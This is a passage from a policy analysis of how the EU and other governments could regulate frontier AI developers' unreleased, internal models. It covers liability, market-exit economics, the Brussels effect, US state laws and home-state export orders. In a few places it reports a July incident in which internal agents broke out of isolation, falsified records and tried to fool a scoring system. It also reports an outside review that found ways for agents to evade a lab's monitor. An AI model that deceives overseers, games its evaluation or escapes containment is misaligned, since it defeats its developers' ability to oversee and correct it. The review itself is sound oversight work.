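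The two rulings give fairly specific guidance for drafting AI rules. A regulator should accept safety programmes that work as well as its own, such as compliance with a strict law in the developer's home state. It should treat American and Chinese developers alike, give reasons for its decisions and offer to negotiate with their governments. Following this guidance would not guarantee that a rule survives a WTO challenge, because the rulings concerned shrimp, which are goods. Access to an AI model over the internet is usually a service, and a separate WTO agreement with its own exceptions covers services.

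The refusal of turtle-safe shrimp is an awkward precedent for a company-based rule. The Appellate Body found it hard to see how this helped turtles, and suspending a harmless chatbot because its developer mishandles a different model looks rather similar. The EU could answer that the developer controls both models, whereas a careful fishing crew could not change its government's policy. That distinction is reasonable, but the shrimp rulings don't settle whether it would be enough.

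### Making developers pay for damage

Lawmakers could also leave the AI Act's trigger unchanged and make it easier for victims to claim compensation, which would require no advance inspection. But the EU's main law on dangerous products has its own market trigger.

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and last updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

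This condition follows from the directive's purpose, which is to make companies liable for the products they introduce into commerce. The directive judges a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, a standard that is hard to apply to a research model the public has never heard of. A product's first commercial use in the Union can count as putting it into service, so the directive might cover a model used in Dublin but would not cover one used only in California. It also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

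#### Claims based on fault

Under ordinary negligence law, a company that carelessly damages somebody's property may owe compensation even if it has never sold anything. Under EU rules on cross-border claims, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually applies, wherever the careless act took place. If the attack by OpenAI's models on a German website caused a loss, the website's owner could therefore probably rely on German law.

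The owner would still have a difficult case. A German court would have to accept jurisdiction over an American company. The owner would have to identify the developer, which Hugging Face could not do on its own, and then prove that carelessness in a test thousands of kilometres away caused the loss. Most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. If the owner won and the developer had no assets in Europe, an American court would have to enforce the judgment.

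In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

#### The dispute over new liability rules

The European Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said the AI Act and the revised product liability rules provided partial coverage. Benifei had argued in an interview that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims. He also thought fault and causation were especially hard to prove when an AI system makes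 its own decisions.

The parties that support the Commission's president were divided over AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Socialists wanted the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the recent amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, asked for a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

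Van Sparrentak's version would do the most about unreleased models. Reviving the 2022 text would do less, because its disclosure rules applied to high-risk systems, and a model used only for AI research would probably fall outside that category.

Liability has also drawn some interest in the United States. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties matter most here because an internal model has no customers to harm.

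#### When the harm is more than a company can pay

Even generous liability rules have a limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a €2 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by spending €1 billion on better containment. The expected benefit to society is €10 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. But if the developer has only €100 billion to lose, its own expected saving is €500 million, half of what the containment costs, so a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it.

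Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' precautions. But insurers can't cover unlimited losses, and courts may not be able to do much for victims after a catastrophe.

Liability works better for smaller incidents. A developer can afford to pay for stolen data or a damaged website, and the prospect of many such claims would give it a reason to improve containment, which might also prevent something worse. This incentive depends on victims finding out who harmed them.

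### Developers outside the market and state projects

A regulator has no leverage to enforce a company-based rule against a developer that does no business in its territory. Such a developer might be funded by investors, sell only at home, or use its models to trade on financial markets. The EU would have no local revenue to seize and no product to suspend. A European victim could sue, but would probably have to collect any damages abroad. A developer that does sell in Europe might also leave, depending on how much the market is worth to it.

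A state-run project would be even harder for the EU to regulate. A government laboratory needs no customers, and the due diligence directive applies to companies, not ministries. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. International law also generally protects a state from being sued in another country's courts over acts of government. If the United States or China moved its most capable models into a secret national programme, European officials would have to deal with the government itself instead of regulating a company.

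## How much pressure the threat of losing a market can exert

Even a well-drafted rule for foreign developers works only if they want to keep selling in the regulator's territory. A developer that faces an expensive safety duty can comply, keep selling without complying and risk a penalty, or leave the market.

### The choice between complying, breaking the rule and leaving

Let π be the company's yearly profit from the market and c the yearly cost of compliance, including any delay to its internal work. Let p be the chance that the regulator penalises the company for breaking the rule, and F the size of the penalty. Complying is then worth π − c, breaking the rule is worth π − pF on average, and leaving is worth 0. A company that cares only about money complies if c is at most π and at most pF.

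Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps 40 percent of that EU revenue as profit, so π is $4 billion. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which here is $1.5 billion. If the developer has a 50 percent chance of receiving that fine, the expected fine is $750 million.

| Option | Formula | If compliance costs $500 million | If compliance costs $1 billion |
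|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | π − c | $3.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Keep selling and break the rule | π − pF | $3.25 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Leave the market | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The European business is worth $4 billion a year, but the company would spend no more than $750 million to comply with the rule, because it could pay a fine and keep the business. It would therefore obey the rule if doing so cost $500 million and break it if doing so cost $1 billion.

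Losing the market would be a much stronger threat. If the penalty were the fine plus a year's European profit, F would be $5.5 billion, and at the same odds the company would spend up to $2.75 billion on compliance. But the Commission is less likely to ban a product than to fine its maker, since a ban would also hurt the European firms that use it. With a one-in-ten chance of a year's ban and a one-in-two chance of the fine, the company would spend up to $1.15 billion.

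For a model used only in-house, the probability of a fine, p, is probably well below one half, because the regulator first has to find out about the breach. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of detecting the breach and then a one-in-two chance of imposing the fine, the expected value of a $1.5 billion fine is only $150 million.

The formula leaves out some reasons to comply. A company that pays a fine may still have to obey the rule afterwards, so breaking it might only delay compliance. The violation could also drive away customers, or employees who care about safety.

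### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is about the size of the company in the example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

The example's profit margin is harder to match to OpenAI's figures. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports an operating loss of about $10.9 billion for the same quarter. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's statement that the company "remains far off from profitability". A $1.5 billion fine would equal about 13 days of losses at that quarter's rate.

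A company that loses money overall can still have good reason to stay in Europe, because its European sales may be profitable. Only the costs that leaving would save should count against π. If OpenAI left, it would save the cost of serving its European customers, which is mostly computing power, but it would still have to pay to train its models.

The profit margin affects which threat matters. If it were 5 percent instead of 40, π would be $500 million, less than the expected fine, and the company would leave if compliance cost more than $500 million. Investors might object to losing a fifth of the company's revenue, since they are funding its losses in the hope of growth, but leaving would free computing power for research.

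### Why faster AI research makes compliance more expensive

Most safety paperwork is a small burden on a frontier developer compared with a delay to its research. How much a delay hurts the developer depends on how much the delayed model would have helped.

Suppose the example company's research is worth $1 billion a month without a new internal model, and a rule requires the company to test the model for two months before staff can use it.

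- If the model would increase research output by 20 percent, the wait costs $400 million and the company complies.
- If the model would double output, the wait costs $2 billion and the company prefers to risk the fine.
- If the model would quadruple output, the wait costs $6 billion, more than the company's entire European profit. It would leave Europe before it complied, however large the penalty.

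Anthropic estimates that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, which would put the cost between the first two figures. The estimate covers AI in general, so a single new model would probably speed up research less.

A developer in a close race might value the two months even more, because rivals that don't sell in Europe could use the time to catch up. The regulator would then have the least influence when internal models were most useful, and perhaps most dangerous. Better models should also bring in more European revenue, which would raise both π and the maximum fine. But the regulator's influence would still decline if the value of faster research grew more quickly than sales.

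### How duties triggered by release can discourage release

A developer can sometimes avoid legal duties on a new model without leaving Europe, by continuing to sell an older one there. Suppose selling the new model in Europe would add $600 million to the developer's profit before compliance costs, but meeting the duties would cost $700 million. The developer would make more money by withholding the model from Europe, and could still use it in-house, where European law may not apply.

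Under a company-based rule, withholding the model from Europe would not reduce the company's duties, because they would cover every model it used. However, the company would have more reason to give up its European business altogether.

European obligations alone rarely give a developer a reason to withhold a model everywhere, since it can still sell the model in other countries. The incentive would be stronger if the United States and other large markets also imposed expensive obligations on released models. For now, other motives probably matter more. None of Mowshowitz's suggested explanations for Anthropic's decision to hold back Model 2 involved European law.

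### Products that companies delayed or withheld

Technology companies have held products back from Europe several times, mostly because of privacy or competition law.

| Product | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access | OpenAI restored access on 28 April 2023, after adding privacy information and controls |
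| Google's Bard chatbot | Google opened it to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but postponed the EU launch when the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information | Google launched it in the EU on 13 July 2023, with more privacy controls |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold the features back, citing EU competition rules | The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025 |
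| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them, citing unpredictable regulation | Meta's September 2024 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU |

OpenAI, Google and Apple all returned within a year, which suggests that large companies are reluctant to give up European customers. OpenAI made changes in less than a month to return to a single country. But adding a privacy setting is easy, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a company would slow its own research to stay in Europe. A company can also withhold one model for longer while it continues to do business there, as Meta did.

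Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. However, Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the AI Act still binds companies that don't sign.

In *The EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May says companies face some pressure to sign, from the AI Office and from the example of competitors. The firm expects signatories to enjoy more goodwill, though signing does not conclusively prove compliance. It also warns that uncertainty about the Act's reach could lead some companies to delay or withhold products.

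### The Brussels effect

A company that stays in the European market may also adopt European standards elsewhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes how the EU's ambitious product standards can raise standards in other markets. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and a model used only in-house does not meet them well.

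| Condition | What it means | For a model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | The market is too valuable for the company to leave | Met only if the developer sells other products in Europe |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the skill and power to enforce its rules | Partly met, because the AI Office can impose fines but needs the company's help to see the model |
| Strict standards | The regulator chooses stricter rules than other governments | Doubtful, because the EU's strict rules may not cover the model |
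| Inelastic target | The company cannot escape the rules by moving the regulated activity | Not met, because the research already takes place abroad |
| Non-divisibility | Following one standard everywhere is cheaper than following several | Often not met, because staff and customers can use different versions |

The most basic problem is that an internal model gives regulators no inelastic target, meaning one that can't be moved to a country with weaker rules. The EU can regulate the food that Europeans eat wherever it comes from, because a foreign farmer who wants European customers can't move them elsewhere. An internal model has no customers, and its developer can choose where staff use it. A company-based rule would partly solve this by tying duties on the internal model to the company's European customers, whom the company can't move either.

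Early forecasts of a Brussels effect for AI were fairly optimistic. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the effect particularly likely at large US technology companies with systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it might also extend to foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), the Center for AI Policy predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act, even in their American operations.

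Later writers have been more doubtful. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that the effect is passive and depends on how attractive the European market is, while the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls. Many other countries want AI models of their own, and some people in European industry and government consider the Act too burdensome.

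Slaughter and May called the evidence "mixed" in September 2026. South Korea has passed a law with similar features and Brazil has proposed one, but the US federal government, Britain and China have chosen lighter rules.

### Whether safety measures can differ by market

The Brussels effect on frontier developers depends heavily on whether they can treat European customers differently from others. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team deciding whether to prepare safety documents for Europe alone or one package that other regulators can also use. If one package costs less than several, European requirements will spread without other countries adopting European law.

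Christoph therefore wants the AI Office to set a common format for reporting tests. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without repeating the tests. This would help countries that can't demand such information themselves, though the reports could reach more regulators without any developer changing how it contains its models.

Christoph was more pessimistic in an article six weeks later, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. EU privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and running a weaker system elsewhere then made no economic sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and others only the minimum. Preparing a second set of documents costs little, because the developer has already paid for the model. Christoph makes an exception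 for frontier models, since reducing their risks may mean changing the model itself. Even then, he thinks the EU must specify its requirements early enough to influence development.

Iradukunda (2025), whose argument Schwab and colleagues also summarise, concludes instead that companies that sign the Code of Practice will end up following it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

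At least one example supports Iradukunda's view. Anthropic decided to add hidden marks to its models' text worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the AI Act. Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may instead have wanted to save computing power, because running separate models for different regions can take a great deal of it. But that kind of burden leads companies to apply a European standard everywhere.

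Even if Iradukunda is right about markets, a developer can still give its staff a different model from the one it gives customers. Customers in Berlin and Boston may use the same restricted model while researchers in San Francisco use a version that obeys any request. Developers already make such versions, so this takes little extra work.

Some precautions are harder to limit to commercial models. If a developer improves the security of the computers that store its commercial models, it will probably keep internal models there too. It will probably also test internal models with the same tools and staff. European rules may therefore do more to prevent the theft of internal models than to stop those models from misbehaving during research.

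### Leicht's case against regulating frontier development from abroad

In January 2026 Anton Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that governments without frontier developers should largely give up trying to influence how others build AI. He rejected the defence that these governments only regulate their own markets. In his view, a market rule regulates development in practice if a company can't sell in a vital market without changing how it develops its models.

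Leicht does not think such rules can survive once they become burdensome. A developer that finds a requirement too annoying can use its economic weight and ask the US government for help. He also thinks foreign technology rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can establish them before opposition forms. EU privacy law benefited from this, but AI now gets too much political attention. He calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", but doubts that the transparency it brings adds enough to California's law to justify the effort.

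Leicht also objects that a government that confronts the United States over frontier AI uses up influence it may need for its own interests. He would rather these countries prepare for criminal misuse, economic disruption and conflict. In *The Awareness Gap*, he argues that American and Chinese developers would keep their home markets even if much of the world adopted rules that reduced AI revenue. He accepts that investors would probably be less ambitious without global sales, so foreign markets could still have some influence on the pace of development.

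World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. It also cites a Reuters report that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after large technology companies objected. Some pressure also came from EU governments and from within the Commission.

This pressure reduces p in the company's calculation. If the threat of tariffs cut the chance of a fine from one in two to one in ten, the expected fine in the example would fall from $750 million to $150 million. A developer's wish to keep selling may also become irrelevant if its home government restricts exports of its models, as the United States did in June 2026.

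But European governments didn't give way completely, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

Schwab and colleagues agree with Leicht that these governments can't bind frontier developers by acting alone, but argue that governments can still do useful work at home. Eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Others could give their evaluators that power without waiting for an international agreement. A country without that power could record serious incidents and share the information with the AI Office.

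Schwab and colleagues also suggest that if several large economies required the same things of the AI systems they bought, developers would have more reason to respond, wherever they were based. The rules are currently hard to combine because the EU and South Korea use different computing thresholds and most of the other jurisdictions rely on written descriptions of the technology.

A larger joint market would put more pressure on companies only if its new members also imposed penalties or were willing to suspend sales. If more countries joined the EU and doubled the example company's profit from the regulated market to $8 billion, the company would still spend no more than $750 million on compliance as long as its expected fine stayed the same.

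This is a good answer to the claim that these governments are wasting their time, but it doesn't refute Leicht's prediction about burdensome rules. So far the EU has mainly asked frontier developers for documents, tests and answers to questions, which are a small burden compared with a long delay to their research. The Commission has not yet insisted on such a delay over the US government's objections.

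## Relying on the developer's home state and on voluntary access

The country where a frontier developer is based has powers that no foreign regulator has. Its officials can enter the company's offices, its courts can order staff to testify, and its legislature can give someone the power to stop a training run. If the United States controlled internal models well, people in other countries would benefit even if their own governments had no rules.

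In the United States, duties on internal models come from individual states. California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes these laws as focused on transparency and reporting rather than restricting what developers build. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's is in force.

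### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 applies whether or not a model is sold. It covers catastrophic risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The victims don't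 have to be Californian or American.

A large developer has three main duties that apply to internal use:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.
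- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These duties give officials information but no power to stop a model. The developer writes its own framework, and SB 53 doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate.

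The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the July break-in. The incident caused no reported injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is the most likely to apply, since the agents falsified some records and communicated when OpenAI had meant to isolate them. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system, or that the incident didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

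New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Assembly's text of the amendment, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's definitions but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California.

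Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This filing is closer to a business registration than to a licence to train a model. The company gives its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pays a fee. It doesn't have to describe the model or show that the model is safe, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York's text has a similar filing rule.

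The Illinois audits may be more useful. Auditors can read unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer is allowed to have a financial interest in the other. But the audits check only whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
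| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who else may see incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
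| Who else may see summaries of internal risk | Nobody named | "Other governmental entities" | Nobody named |
| Maximum penalty for a reporting violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What a foreign government may see

Anyone can read the public documents. DLA Piper points out that one state's transparency rules can therefore have national effects, and officials in Seoul or Berlin can use the same documents. These laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives foreign readers somewhat more reason to trust what developers publish.

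However, developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety or US national security. They must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to someone else. A company can therefore describe its general approach to internal risk without naming the models it keeps in-house.

Foreign governments have much less access to the confidential reports. California and Illinois list who may receive an incident report, and neither list includes a foreign government. The summaries of internal risk are even more restricted, since only officials with a specific need to know may see them. If a Californian official wanted to warn Germany about a dangerous internal model, SB 53 would not expressly authorize them to send the company's report. The obvious route for an incident report would be through the federal government, which could decide whether to pass it on.

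New York is more open. Its office may share both incident reports and summaries of internal risk with "other governmental entities", and the text doesn't limit these to American ones. It can consider an incident's severity, any need to coordinate with other agencies, trade secrets and national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the regulator can choose whether to pass on incident reports, so a foreign government could ask for one but not insist on it.

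The 24-hour rule might help in an emergency. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and none requires that authority to be American. If an escaped agent were about to disable a hospital in Berlin, the German police would arguably qualify. But this reading is untested, and the rule covers only imminent danger of death or serious injury.

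SB 53 gives little protection to employees who warn a foreign regulator. It covers safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. An engineer in San Francisco who used the EU AI Office's whistleblower channel could not rely on it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns conduct during an internal test, so it could show whether a home state can hold a developer responsible for models it never meant to sell.

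The lawsuit could help people abroad even if California loses. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and some of these may become public, so outsiders could learn more than OpenAI has chosen to disclose. But a settlement could keep the documents private, and a lawsuit over past harm can't replace supervision of a model that is still running.

### Congress and the power to override state law

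Congress could strengthen these protections or remove them. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

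Three senators were negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

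A power to block releases would have the same gap as market-access regulation, since a developer could still use a dangerous model in-house. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue more broadly in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies use and contain them, which is where OpenAI's precautions failed in July.

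If Congress adopted a release-only power and overrode SB 53, American law could become stricter for public models and weaker for internal ones. The result would depend on the wording of the federal law, since a duty of care that applied from the start of training could do more than SB 53, while one limited to products on sale would do less.

SB 53 already gives way to federal law where the two conflict. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter if the government became a major customer for models that companies don't sell to the public. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the federal government has not challenged the California or New York laws, but thinks the Illinois law may be more exposed to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

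#### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stronger federal law in November 2026. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would directly affect internal deployment. A developer could avoid such a delay in the EU by giving up its European sales, but it can't leave the United States so easily, because its staff and data centres are there. Its American rivals would face the same delay, but Chinese rivals would not, which gives opponents an argument against any long wait.

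Foreign governments would benefit from the delay without having to enforce it, but they would have no say in which training the American government considered too risky. Anthropic would help shape rules that apply to its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use regulation for its own benefit. That objection is a reason to look closely at who sets the thresholds and chooses the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the delay would be useless.

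### China

China's main published rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so the measures don't cover a model that a developer keeps in-house or sells only abroad.

This may matter less in China than a similar gap would in California, because the Chinese government can pressure companies in other ways. But foreign governments can't easily predict when it would do so, and the measures give them no right to information about internal models.

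Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can examine those models closely after release. They learn little from this about any stronger model the developer has not released.

### Access by invitation

Developers sometimes show outsiders more than the law requires. Britain's AI Security Institute is the main example of such an outsider in a country without a frontier developer. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis relays Anthropic's account of preparing to launch its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The company worked with the institute, the US government and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

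The institute has also taken part in tests of models without their usual safeguards. In July it and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two bodies compared it with leading American models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. The strongest of these completed an attack on a simulated company network in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded once. A government may learn more about the versions that a company's own staff use from such tests than from tests of the public product.

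These examples involve models that the developers had released or were preparing to release. A company has less reason to submit a model it plans to keep in-house, because it does not need a good review for a launch. Even if it did submit one, it could decide which version to provide, when and for how long.

METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring shows how much invited outsiders can learn about internal work. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could evade it. They also found that, when the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models.

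The review was more useful than any summary the company could have written, because the researchers could check whether the monitoring worked. This narrows the gap Kwon and Casper describe between what developers know and what regulators can verify. The review also led to a change before anyone had to prove that OpenAI had broken a law.

But a foreign government can't rely on access that a company can withdraw. OpenAI agreed to this review after a public embarrassment. A developer with a worse problem but no public incident might have more reason to refuse.

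### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A home state can also take away foreigners' access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners in the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for every customer.

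The government was reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to press reports that Christakis cites, Amazon had raised the problem, and senior officials considered it dangerous. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one specific context, that the company could fix it, and that other public models could produce similar results. Officials reportedly gave the company a ninety-minute ultimatum, and they did not consult allies.

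Woodward and Rogoyski see the episode as proof that a home state can withdraw access to frontier AI within days, even from its allies. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

Christakis disputes the claim, made by many European politicians, that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When they turned to a legal order, export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and export controls apply to foreigners by design. This seems right, but it offers other countries little reassurance, because a US order can cut Europe off without being aimed at it.

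The US government also has limited legal power to stop Americans from using an American model at home, which matters more for internal models. Christakis finds no obvious basis for doing so in export control. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce something than to making them stop. The federal government has no power to recall AI models, although it can recall some other products.

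If the danger had come from a misaligned research model, a similar order could have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from it while their American colleagues kept working on it. Christakis calls this a first reading of the law and accepts that American lawyers may have other theories. But the government used a tool that restricts access by nationality, which is a poor way to control a model that might escape from anyone.

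### Whether foreigners can rely on the home state

Supporters of home-state law can point out that only the home state can inspect or stop an internal model without the company's help. California already requires reports on internal use, while the EU is still arguing about whether its Act applies. The home state's own residents are also in danger. The main victim in July was an American company, so the United States had its own good reasons to want better containment.

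A home state acting in its own interest may still require too little precaution, though. Suppose the United States could require a precaution that would cost its developers $10 billion and reduce the expected harm worldwide by $30 billion, with Americans receiving a quarter of that benefit. The precaution would save Americans $7.5 billion, less than it costs, so a government that counted only the costs and benefits to its own residents would not require it, even though it would leave the world $20 billion better off.

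If the precaution reduced expected harm by $100 billion instead, the American share would be $25 billion, and the same government would require it. Foreigners can therefore rely on the home state more for protection against the very worst risks than against moderate ones, as long as it estimates the risks correctly. A race with China makes the government less likely to require precautions, because a delay then seems to mean losing national power as well as money.

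State laws also exclude some risks that foreigners might fear most. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York and Illinois make the same exclusion. If a federal agency lawfully used an unreleased model in a way that endangered people abroad, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws.

For now, foreigners have more to gain from American law than from any other single source of control over internal models, but it protects them mainly when their interests match those of Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and use open-weight models as a backup. These steps would help if the United States cut off supply again, but they would not make an internal model in California any safer.

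Foreign governments could obtain better information more easily than a veto over American research. California and Illinois could add foreign safety authorities to their lists of recipients, at least for incidents that affect their countries. Neither state would have to give up control of its companies, though federal officials might object on national security grounds. New York may not need to change its law, because its new office might interpret "other governmental entities" to include foreign governments. From January, a foreign government whose residents had been harmed could test this by asking the office for the report.

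## Using control of chips, equipment and data centres

Developers need many computers to train and run a frontier model, even one they never release. Countries with no frontier developer supply some of the chipmaking machines, memory and processors needed for those computers, and a few also host data centres. This may give them leverage over a model even if nobody sells it. So far, governments have used such leverage mainly to obtain AI or to hold back a rival, not to make developers more careful.

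### Who supplies the hardware

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI processors, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them. It uses lithography machines, which print extremely fine circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly.

| Input | Main supplier outside the US and China | Share | American alternative |
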